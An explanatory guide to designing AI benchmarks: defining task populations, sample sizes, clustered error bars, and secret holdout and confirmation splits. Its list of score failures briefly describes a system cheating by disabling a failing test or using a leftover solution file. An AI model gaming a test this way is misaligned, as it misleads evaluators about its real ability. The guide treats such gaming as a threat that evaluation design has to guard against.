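# Building and Maintaining a Trustworthy AI Benchmark: Data Splits, Hidden Tests, Baselines and Versions

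## What a benchmark score claims and how it can be wrong

An AI capability benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The tasks can be exam questions, mathematics problems or bugs to fix in real software. Someone runs an AI system on the tasks, counts the answers that pass and reports the result, usually as a percentage.

Many people who rely on these percentages never look at a single task. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited business decision-makers and procurement specialists, as well as technical staff, to comment on its draft testing guidance because they read the reports too (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). AI developers publish scores when they launch a model and also use them internally. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* ties accurate measurement of its models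 to decisions about deployment and safety. A faulty benchmark can distort all of these decisions. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI gave up on two prominent coding benchmarks between February and July 2026, after recommending the second as a replacement for the first.

### One item, from instructions to score

Our example is an invented benchmark, with invented results, of 1,200 software-repair tasks, 20 from each of 60 code repositories. (A repository holds a project's source code and the record of its changes.) The tasks work much like those of SWE-bench, a real benchmark of bug reports from open-source projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

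Each task, with its instructions, environment and scoring rule, is an *item*. One item might involve fixing a calendar library that shows weekly meetings an hour late after the clocks change. To create it, the benchmark maker would find the bug report, save the code from before a programmer fixed the bug, write the instructions, and choose the tests that a repair has to pass.

The evaluator then runs the *harness*, the software that gives items to a system, supplies its tools and limits, and records what it does. For the calendar bug, the harness opens an isolated copy of the repository, passes on the bug report and lets the system read files and run commands for, say, an hour. The evaluator chooses that time limit, the wording around the bug report, the number of attempts and how much computation the system may spend on reasoning, all of which can change the score.

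The developer controls the system, including its training data, but many evaluators reach a model through a third party that hosts it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, run by ten governments and blocs, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. For instance, one host may compress the model's numbers to save memory or let it process less text at a time.

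For the calendar bug, the system's answer is a change to the code. The *grader*, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer passes, applies the change to a clean copy and runs *hidden tests*, which neither the system nor its developer can see. SWE-bench is less strict than this invented benchmark because it hides the tests only from the model, and a developer can look them up in the public benchmark. Some SWE-bench tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. Others pass both before and after a proper fix, and catch repairs that break something else. An item counts as solved only if every test passes. Essays and other open-ended answers can't be tested this way, so evaluators often have a language model grade them using a written marking scheme, and then need to compare its marks with human marks on a sample.

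Last, the evaluator turns passes and failures into a score, which can be done in more than one way. Suppose the system has an even chance of fixing the calendar bug on each independent try. Averaged over single tries, it scores 50% on this item. If the evaluator allows four tries and counts the item as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things, so readers need to know which one the chart shows.

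One organisation can be more than one of benchmark maker, evaluator and model developer. For example, a company that tests its own model on a public benchmark is both developer and evaluator, so it chooses the settings used to produce its own score.

### What the percentage stands for

Suppose a system passes 600 of the 1,200 items. For those 1,200 bugs, 50% is close to a plain count, though not quite one, since the same system may pass an item today and fail it tomorrow. But programmers have already fixed those bugs, and a buyer wants to know how often the system would repair bugs of this kind, including ones nobody has reported yet. For that purpose, 50% is an estimate of the system's pass rate on the *task population*, the full class of tasks that a score is meant to cover.

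NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) uses *benchmark accuracy* for performance on the fixed set of questions and *generalized accuracy* for performance on the wider population of questions. It analyses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and gives wider error bars for generalized accuracy, because that estimate also depends on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

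Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out when the step from the fixed set to the population is sound. Write $f$ for the system, $x_i$ for item $i$ and $y_i$ for whatever the grader checks the answer against, and let the loss $\ell$ be 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. The share of failures among $n$ items is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

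and the score is $1 - \hat{R}(f)$. The quantity of interest is the expected failure rate on a fresh item from the population, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$. The first is a valid estimate of the second if the items are independent of the system (so nobody trained it on them), if they are independent draws from one and the same distribution, and if there are enough of them.

The invented benchmark only partly meets the second condition. Twenty bugs from one repository share code, conventions and often the same few programmers. A system that handles one will probably handle several others, so 1,200 such items carry less information than 1,200 unrelated ones would.

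Even when all three conditions are met, the estimate applies only to the population. Concluding that a model is a competent software engineer because it repairs half of such bugs requires further assumptions, for example that performance on repair work is a fair indicator of performance on design work. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that anyone who draws the larger conclusion should state those assumptions, collect evidence for and against them, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

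How many items are enough? The *standard error* gives a first answer. It is the typical distance between a score and the true rate in the population that arises from chance alone. For $n$ independent pass-or-fail items and a true rate $p$, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 500 items and a rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 500) = 0.0224, or about 2.2 percentage points. About 95% of the time, a score falls within roughly two standard errors of the true rate, so an evaluator who sees 50% should report a range of about 45.6% to 54.4%. Some widely used benchmarks are this size. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that software engineers screened for faulty items, has 500 items. If two systems each took a separate set of 500 items and scored 50% and 53%, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, which is larger than the 3-point gap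 between their scores. Halving the standard error of a single score to 1.1 points takes four times as many items, or 2,000.

The formula accounts only for chance error. Using 50,000 independent items would reduce the standard error to about 0.2 points, but it would not remove a ten-point increase caused by leaked answers.

### How the unseen test set became the standard of proof

Researchers found early on that they needed independent test items. Around 1960, several American laboratories were writing programs to read handwritten characters, and only the inventors of each method had tested it. Two researchers at Bell Labs, Highleyman and Kamentsky, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, recount that the pair then tried other people's methods on this data. A method by Bledsoe and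 Browning, with a reported accuracy of 78.4%, scored 19.6%.

Highleyman mailed the data to anyone who would pay for copying and postage, but warned that it was incomplete as a standard. When Bledsoe repeated his method on it, he trained the program on characters from 40 writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first documented *train-test split*, in which a program learns from one part of the data (the training set) and the researcher scores it on another part that it has never seen (the test set).

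The split between training and test data became routine in the late 1980s, partly because funders had grown wary of AI research, which had often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a program manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, proposed stricter evaluation to address their doubts. He got NIST to prepare shared speech data on which he could grade the projects he funded. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, traces the practice through one of the resulting datasets, TIMIT, a collection of 6,300 recorded utterances released on CD-ROM in 1988 with a training part and a test part. An online archive of datasets at the University of California, Irvine, spread the practice through the rest of machine learning. One veteran of speech research recalled that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves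 every hour.

Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces benchmarking to one simple trick, which is to split the data, let model builders do anything they like with the training set, and have them compete for rank on the test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Hardt's phrase "iron rule" for the norm that followed, by which a new algorithm now gains acceptance largely by beating the best previous result on a relevant benchmark.

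Testing on held-out data is appealing partly because people can accept the result without understanding the model or trusting its inventor. A program that has only memorised its training examples gets no credit for that on the test set. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) also gives a statistical reason for testing this way. If the training and test data come from the same source, any correlations the model learned in training, meaningful or accidental, recur in the test data with the same characteristics. The test result is then a reasonable guide to how the model will do on more data from that source.

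Textbooks advised researchers to lock the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, but in practice researchers evaluated models on popular test sets tens of thousands of times. This seems to have done less damage than one might fear. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe how Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by a margin equal to about five years of progress in the field, but the models that had been better on the old test were still better on the new one. So these benchmarks were much more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how good each one was.

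Even that much may not hold for today's language models. Older models learned from a training set that the benchmark maker had fixed, but language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet, so the benchmark maker controls only the test half of the split. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tried had learned in detail the contents of standard test datasets from Kaggle, the competition platform where they did the work. A developer can therefore break the first condition, that the items are independent of the system, without intending to or noticing.

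### Where the number goes wrong

Most of what spoils a score is one of the following:

- The tasks are the wrong ones. A score on 60 open-source repositories may tell a bank little about its own thirty-year-old payment software. Automatic grading adds to the problem, because it tempts makers to choose whatever a machine can easily mark.
- Test items, answers or close copies are in the system's training data, or the system can look them up. This is *contamination*.
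- Somebody has tuned the system on the same items over and over. The gains that come from fitting one particular test set through repeated feedback, and that vanish on new items, are *adaptive overfitting*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tuning on the items one later reports among the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities.
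- The grader is wrong. It can fail a correct answer (a *false rejection*), for instance because a test insists on an error message that the instructions never mentioned, or pass a wrong one (a *false acceptance*).
- The system cheats. It may switch off the failing test instead of repairing the bug, or find a solution file that somebody left in the environment.
- The comparison is unequal. One system had ten attempts per item and the other had one, or the cheaper-looking system needed a person to pick out its best answer. A fair comparison needs a *matched baseline*, meaning another system on the same items with the same tools, limits and budget.
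- The benchmark changes and keeps its name. If the maker corrects 40 faulty items in March, a score from February and one from April come from two different tests.

Some of these raise a score and others lower it, so a plausible score is weak evidence that none of them is present. Suppose a system can repair 600 of the 1,200 bugs. The hidden tests wrongly reject 60 of those repairs, but leaked answers let the system pass on another 60 bugs that it could not have repaired unaided. It scores 50%, which matches its true repair rate. A second system is equally able, but its developer kept the leaked answers out of its training data. It scores 45% on the same faulty tests.

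## Defining the task population and choosing how many tasks

Before collecting any tasks, the benchmark maker has to define in writing the class of tasks the score will represent. Without a written definition, nobody can check whether the tasks represent that class, and readers of "50% on software repair" will imagine different kinds of tasks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly states that experimenters should name the people, tasks, setting and AI system to which they expect a finding to apply.

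### Writing the definition

For the invented benchmark, the definition might run like this:

- Ability: repairing reported bugs in established open-source software, starting from the bug report and the code. Designing new features and reviewing other people's code fall outside the claim.
- Source: the 4,000 public Python repositories whose maintainers fixed at least 50 bugs in 2025. The maker picks 60 of these at random, then 20 bugs at random from each.
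- Inclusion: the maintainers accepted a fix, and it came with at least one test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.
- Exclusion: reproducing the bug takes special hardware or a paid service, or the report is too vague for an experienced programmer to know what to fix.
- Weights: every repository counts equally.
- Tools and time: a command line, an isolated copy of the repository, no internet, one attempt, one hour.

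"Software engineering" would be too broad for the first line. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) recommends naming the activity instead, because a job label covers many activities with different standards of competence. It also recommends separating what the work requires from what a system does only because of the test environment. For the calendar bug, finding out why meetings show up an hour late is part of the work, but getting an old version of the library to install in the isolated copy may not be.

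The weights can change the score a lot. Suppose 15 of the 60 repositories are large and receive 70% of all the bug reports, and a system repairs 40% of the bugs in those and 60% of the bugs in the other 45. With equal weights it scores 55%, which is its average repair rate across repositories. If each repository counts in proportion to its bug reports, it scores 46%, which is the share of all reported bugs it would repair. It's best to choose the weights before collecting the tasks, because a maker who wants the second number should take more tasks from the large repositories. Otherwise their 300 tasks, out of 1,200, will account for 70% of the score.

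Inclusion and exclusion rules also narrow the population, sometimes more than the maker intended. The rule that every fix must come with a test exists for grading, but it removes every bug whose fix has no test. If those bugs are harder, the benchmark will overstate how often a system can repair bugs in general. So the maker should count the tasks each rule removes and compare them with the tasks that remain.

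*RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks phrased the way users would phrase them, includes a check of this kind. Its makers started with 1,229 tasks from two existing benchmarks and kept 381. They then compared the kept and the excluded tasks by how often systems solved them, how large the fixes were and how evenly the tasks were spread over repositories. For the last comparison they calculated an effective number of repositories. If $k$ repositories supply the fractions $p_1$ to $p_k$ of the tasks, it is

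$$N_{\text{eff}} = 1 / (p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_k^2)$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ equals $k$ when all the fractions are equal and falls as a few of them dominate. The kept tasks were no easier, smaller or more concentrated than the excluded ones.

### Sampled tasks and convenient tasks

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is an example of defining the population first and then creating tasks from it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector they chose the occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer, which gave them 44 occupations. To identify computer-based occupations, they used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists the tasks in each job. A language model labelled every task as digital or not, and an occupation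 qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned their own work into benchmark tasks, at least 30 for each occupation and 1,320 in all.

This is much more than most benchmarks offer, but the tasks aren't a random sample of American office work. The experts chose which of their tasks to contribute, and each occupation supplied about the same number, whatever its share of wages. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data, extensive tacit knowledge or talking to other people. Their instructions give the full context, which real workers often have to find out for themselves. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5, the model they tested, did worse. A GDPval score therefore measures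 performance on well-specified, self-contained computer work in 44 well-paid occupations.

Adding tasks later can make even a carefully defined task population unclear. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks, which bring in 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, and warns that the new set is not weighted by GDP. A system's average result over both sets will not represent a clearly defined population.

The common alternative is a *convenience sample*, made of tasks that were easy to get and easy to score. SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks from 12 repositories, is largely one. According to the counts in *SWE-ABS* (2026), 231 of the tasks come from Django and one comes from Flask, both toolkits for building websites. By the formula above, the 12 repositories are equivalent to about 3.9 of equal size, so a system that is good at Django will look good at software repair in general.

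Convenience also shapes which benchmarks exist, according to *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026). The study used a language model to match a sample of the 72,342 tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most of the benchmark effort went into computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of American workers. Management work is 88% digital but made up 1.4% of the examples, and legal work is 70% digital but made up 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to "methodological convenience", since benchmark makers favour work that is easy to describe in a prompt and check by machine.

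### Whether the tasks measure the ability

A benchmark has *construct validity* to the extent that its tasks measure the ability named in its definition. Good sampling doesn't guarantee this. For example, if systems lost points mostly because of installation problems, the invented benchmark would fail to measure repair skill even with a perfectly random sample from its 4,000 repositories.

The grader can also define success too narrowly. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which project maintainers would have rejected nearly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. A pass rate on such tests may therefore overstate how often a system produces repairs that maintainers would accept.

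Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 for mentions of benchmarks and language models, which left 2,189. A language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored them and what its makers concluded.

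Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% chose any of their tasks at random from a defined range, and 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. About half (53.4%) of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

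These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, so it doesn't show whether those are better or worse.

One of its examples shows how a borrowed test can mislead. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A benchmark made of AIME problems is therefore a poor test of how a model handles large numbers, which language models have tended to find hard. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to test such side skills separately and to study the errors. Failures on the calendar bug and its neighbours support the claim about repair if they come from misread code, but count against it if they come from a required answer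 format.

Another check is to measure the same ability in a second way. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this external validity, meaning that results should hold up across other reasonable versions of the task. The maker of the invented benchmark could ask a few maintainers to grade 50 of the repairs by hand and see whether the systems still rank in the same order.

### Accuracy on the items and accuracy on the population

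Rerunning items improves estimates of what NIST calls benchmark accuracy much more than estimates of generalized accuracy. With enough reruns, an evaluator can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like, but the estimate of generalized accuracy will still depend on which 1,200 bugs the maker happened to draw.

Evaluators often compute one error bar, from the spread of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of its work, that error bar is too wide for benchmark accuracy. It is valid for generalized accuracy, though an evaluator can do better. NIST's proposal is a *generalized linear mixed model*, a standard tool in other fields. In its simplest form, the model gives each system $j$ an ability $\theta_j$ and each item $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, and relates them to the chance $p_{ij}$ that the system passes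 the item:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - b_i, \qquad b_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

The second part treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, so the model accounts for items that the benchmark doesn't contain. The larger $\tau^2$ is, the more the items vary in difficulty, and the more the result depends on which ones the maker drew.

NIST ran 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the plain averages, with narrower error bars. The mixed model also estimated each question's difficulty. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were poor predictors of which questions the models would get wrong. Either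 different questions are hard for models than for people, or the labels were poor.

The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between runs on the same question, which a percentage doesn't show. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, a model's results on any one question were fairly consistent, and most of the variation was between questions. On the arguments, models were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. An evaluator who wants a more precise score would do best to add new questions for the table problems, and could gain more from repeated runs on the arguments.

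All this depends on extra assumptions, such as task difficulties following a bell curve. An evaluator can check some of them against the data, and sometimes finds a flaw in the benchmark by doing so.

### How many items

The number of items depends on the smallest difference that the maker wants the benchmark to detect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for two systems, A and B, that take the same $n$ independent items:

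$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \; \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The $z$ value of 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the $z$ value of 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the systems' chances of passing varies from item to item. Each of the other two terms is one system's run-to-run variation, $\sigma^2$, divided by the number of attempts per item, $K$.

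In Miller's example, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and there is no run-to-run variation. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 items, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. (Miller's example pairs 1/9 with a correlation of 0.5 between the systems' scores, but under its other assumptions 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. At 0.5, the answer would be 727.)

The formula divides by $\delta^2$, so halving the difference quadruples the number of items needed. On the same assumptions, 88 items are enough for a 10-point difference, but a 1-point difference takes about 8,700.

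The advised 1,000 items are likely too few for a benchmark like the invented one, where each system gets one attempt per item and either passes or fails. Elsewhere Miller uses a run-to-run variance of 1/6 for each system. With that value, reliably detecting a 3-point difference takes about 3,900 items with one attempt each, or about 1,260 with ten. With 1,200 independent items and one attempt each, the benchmark could reliably detect only differences of about 5.4 points or more. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does calculations of this kind.

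Showing that two systems are equally good requires a separate sample-size calculation, because failing to find a difference may only mean that the benchmark was too small. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many items an evaluator needs to show that a compressed model's accuracy is within a set margin of the original's. Across the benchmarks it examined, the median was 1,855 items for a margin of 2 points either way, even if the true difference is zero, and 7,420 for the tightest margin it considered.

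Some items also contribute nothing to a comparison. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports results for twelve models on a 406-item test of Indian financial regulation. All twelve passed 143 of the items and none passed 5 others, so 148 items separated no pair of models. The share of such items tends to grow as a benchmark approaches saturation. The count that matters is the number of items in the part of the benchmark that produces the score, since a maker who splits 1,200 items into several sets can't use all of them for one result.

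### Why related tasks count for less

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent, which 20 bugs from one repository are not. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one village. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes its correction from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. The *design effect* is the factor by which such grouping increases the variance of a score. For groups of $m$ items each, it is

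$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If $\rho$ is 0, tasks from one repository are no more alike than any others, and $D$ is 1. If $\rho$ is 1, the 20 tasks always pass or fail together, $D$ is 20, and they're worth one task.

With $m = 20$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so 500 items carry as much information as about 172 independent ones (500 / 2.9). The standard error of a 50% score rises by a factor of √2.9, from 2.2 to 3.8 points.

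The maker can reduce the design effect by taking fewer tasks from each of more repositories. With $\rho$ still at 0.1 and a score of 50%, the options compare as follows:

| Repositories | Tasks from each | Items | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 1.4 | 357 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 2.9 | 172 | 3.8 |
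| 25 | 48 | 1,200 | 5.7 | 211 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 2.9 | 414 | 2.5 |

Going from 500 to 1,200 tasks within the same 25 repositories barely reduces the standard error, which would stay above 3.1 points even with unlimited tasks from those repositories. A hundred repositories with five tasks each give nearly the precision of the full 1,200-task benchmark, although preparing a working environment for each new repository also takes effort.

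The value of 0.1 for $\rho$ is only an illustration, and the true value could well be higher. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) studied code changes that AI agents had submitted to public repositories, and put the correlation within a repository at about 0.26 for whether the project rejected a change. This is only indirect evidence about benchmark items, because rejection depends on the maintainers as well as the code, and because Russo measured the correlation on an underlying scale that gives higher values than plain yes-or-no outcomes do. If $\rho$ were 0.26, the design effect would be 5.9, and the 1,200 items would be worth about 200 independent ones.

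*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) contains 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 118 expert-written rules. De Silva, Patel and colleagues calculate that these questions provide about as much statistical information as 130 independent ones. The top three models scored within a point of each other, and statistical tests that accounted for the grouping of questions by rule couldn't distinguish them.

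Once results are in, the evaluator no longer has to guess $\rho$. Miller's *clustered standard error* uses the scores themselves. For each group $c$, the evaluator takes the difference between every item's score and the overall average, and adds these differences up to a total $T_c$. With $n$ items in all, the standard error is then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} T_c^2}$$

If scores on the items in a group tend to be above or below average together, their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger, so the correction is worth computing for each benchmark.

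This method gives error bars that are too narrow when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of about 50 groups as a minimum. By that rule, the 60 repositories in the invented benchmark are just enough, but 25 would be too few.

To compare two systems on the same items, the evaluator should subtract one system's score from the other's on each item and compute the clustered standard error of those differences. A repository that is hard for both systems lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out in the difference. Multiplying the variance of the difference by 2.9 could therefore be badly wrong, and *Who Gets Named* (2026) notes that the usual design effect corrects in the wrong direction for such comparisons.

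Having few repositories can still limit a comparison, even when the gap is large. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two set-ups of one model on tasks from 11 of SWE-bench Verified's repositories. One set-up's solve rate was 17.2 percentage points higher. It led in six repositories and tied in the other five. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value for this repository-level result was 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

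## Dividing the tasks into development, holdout and confirmation sets

Developers need some tasks that they can read, because nobody can improve a repair system without looking at the repairs that failed. Evaluators need other tasks that no developer has seen. The maker therefore divides the items into sets. Three rules define each set: who may see the items, who may see the scores, and how often anyone may run a system on them. The 1,200 items of the invented benchmark fall into four sets:

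| Set | Who sees the items | Who sees the scores | How often it may be used | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Anyone | Anyone | Without limit | 300 items, 15 repositories |
| Holdout | The evaluator | The developer, as one overall score | A fixed number of times | 500 items, 25 repositories |
| Confirmation | The evaluator | Anyone, once the test is over | Once | 240 items, 12 repositories |
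| Reserve | The maker | Nobody outside the maker's team | Not until it replaces other items | 160 items, 8 repositories |

The holdout set is the largest because most published scores will come from it. The development set can be smaller, since developers can also practise on other public repair tasks.

### Why the holdout set can't confirm a claim

The holdout and confirmation items are equally secret, but the two sets differ in whether their scores have influenced any decision. Suppose a developer writes eight versions of a prompt, has each one scored on the holdout set and keeps the best. The developer hasn't seen any of the items, but the holdout scores determined the choice of prompt. The holdout set has therefore become part of development, and the chosen prompt's score on it will tend to be too high. A fair estimate has to come from the confirmation set, which had no influence on the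 choice.

*An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) shows the effect with AI coding agents. The agents tried to combine 23 forecasts of euro-area economic growth into one with the smallest possible error. In three separate searches, they ran 661 experiments and saw the method's error on data up to 2016 after each one. All three winning methods beat a simple average of the forecasts on that data, with errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller. Shin then scored each winner once on data from 2017 to 2025, assembled only after the searches had ended. The advantage shrank to 5.5% for the first method and 19% for the second, and the third did 9% worse than the simple average. The new data covered only 36 quarters, too few for any of these differences from the simple average to be statistically significant.

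Comparing systems on tasks their developers already know can also rank them in the wrong order. The ARC Prize Foundation runs competitions on ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks made of puzzles that people find easy. In its published results for 2024, one entry scored 62.8% on the public evaluation puzzles and another scored 58.5%. On hidden puzzles, the first scored 47.5% and the second 53.6%. There were only 100 hidden puzzles, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

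The gap can also be small. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system whose developer tuned its settings on 120 public evaluation puzzles. The system scored 76.1% on those puzzles and 72.9% on 120 hidden ones, a difference that chance alone could produce. The developer could measure this difference only by testing on hidden puzzles.

### The same set under different names

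Projects use the same names for different things, so readers should check the three rules behind a name.

- *Validation set*: Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategist*, let an AI agent design problem-solving methods and show it only overall scores on the validation set, which makes that a holdout set. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, a benchmark of Thai legal questions, publish their validation set with its answers, so it is a development set.
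- *Hidden set* and *test set*: Lu and colleagues pick the winning method with a "hidden set", another holdout set, and keep a "test set" for final confirmation. Shin's "holdout" is a confirmation set in the terms used here, because Shin scored it once.
- *Public leaderboard*: in ARC Prize's competitions on Kaggle, this shows entrants' scores on puzzles they can't see. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports 87.22 on one such leaderboard. By contrast, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) uses the name for scores on coding tasks that anyone can download. The first comes from a holdout set and the second from a development set.
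- *Private leaderboard*: this shows entrants' final scores on a separate group of hidden items. It is the closest of these to a confirmation set.
- *Semi-private set*: the maker doesn't publish the items, but the evaluator sends them to outside companies to test models that run only on those companies' servers. It usually serves as a holdout set, with some risk of a leak.
- *Blind set*: this can mean almost anything. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, plans a translation benchmark with 180 "blind" items that will be public, and asks developers to promise not to look at them.

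### Making the split

The maker should split by the largest unit whose items share information, which in the invented benchmark is the repository. Suppose the calendar bug went into the confirmation set and a bug reported in the same library three months later went into the development set. The saved code for the later bug would already contain the fix for the calendar bug, and developers could read it. Even without such a leak, a developer who has studied 15 bugs in a repository knows a lot about the other five. All 20 bugs therefore go into the same set. Two repositories that copy code from each other count as one unit.

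The unit to split by varies between benchmarks. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) points out that invoices from one supplier, or statements from one account, may not be independent. A set of essays might need splitting by author. Questions that a program generated from the same template belong in the same set, as do the maintenance questions that De Silva and colleagues generated from the same expert-written rule.

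The unit can also be a time period, as in Shin's split at the end of 2016. This suits claims about future performance, since the system is tested on events later than any its developer worked on. But Shin warns that a language model may remember the later period from its training, even if nobody gives it the data. All the bugs in the invented benchmark date from 2025, so splitting them by month would do little to prevent this problem with a model trained in 2026. The maker would have to collect newer bugs.

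Next, the maker looks for near-duplicates that would end up in different sets. A cheap first pass compares the wording of the bug reports. Akarajaradwong and colleagues use a suitable measure for another purpose, to see how much an amendment changed a law. It counts the different three-character sequences in each text. If one text has $n_1$ of them, the other has $n_2$, and $s$ occur in both, the distance between the texts is

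$$1 - \frac{s}{n_1 + n_2 - s}$$

If two reports each contain 200 distinct sequences and share 150 of them, they have 250 between them, so their distance is 1 − 150/250 = 0.4. A person can then read the closest pairs and, for each true duplicate, either drop one of the reports or put the repositories that both came from in the same set.

Two bugs can need the same repair even if their descriptions differ, so comparing the wording of tasks won't catch every overlap. The maker can also compare solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of small games without instructions, describes such a test. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

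The maker then *stratifies* the split, which means sorting the units into groups by difficulty and dividing each group among the sets. For instance, the maker could run an older model on its own computers to attempt every bug, rank the 60 repositories by the model's success rate, and cut the list into three bands of 20. From each band, five repositories drawn at random go to the development set, eight or nine to the holdout set, four to the confirmation set and two or three to the reserve. Without this step, a set of only 12 repositories could easily turn out much harder than the others.

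Before releasing anything, the maker records a *hash* of each set. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the fingerprint. If the maker publishes the hashes now and opens the confirmation set in a year, an auditor with access to the files can check that nobody has swapped items. The maker should keep the seed of the random draw secret for as long as the sets are secret, because a developer who had the seed and the list of repositories could work out which repositories are in the secret sets and practise on them.

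### Fixing the plan before opening the confirmation set

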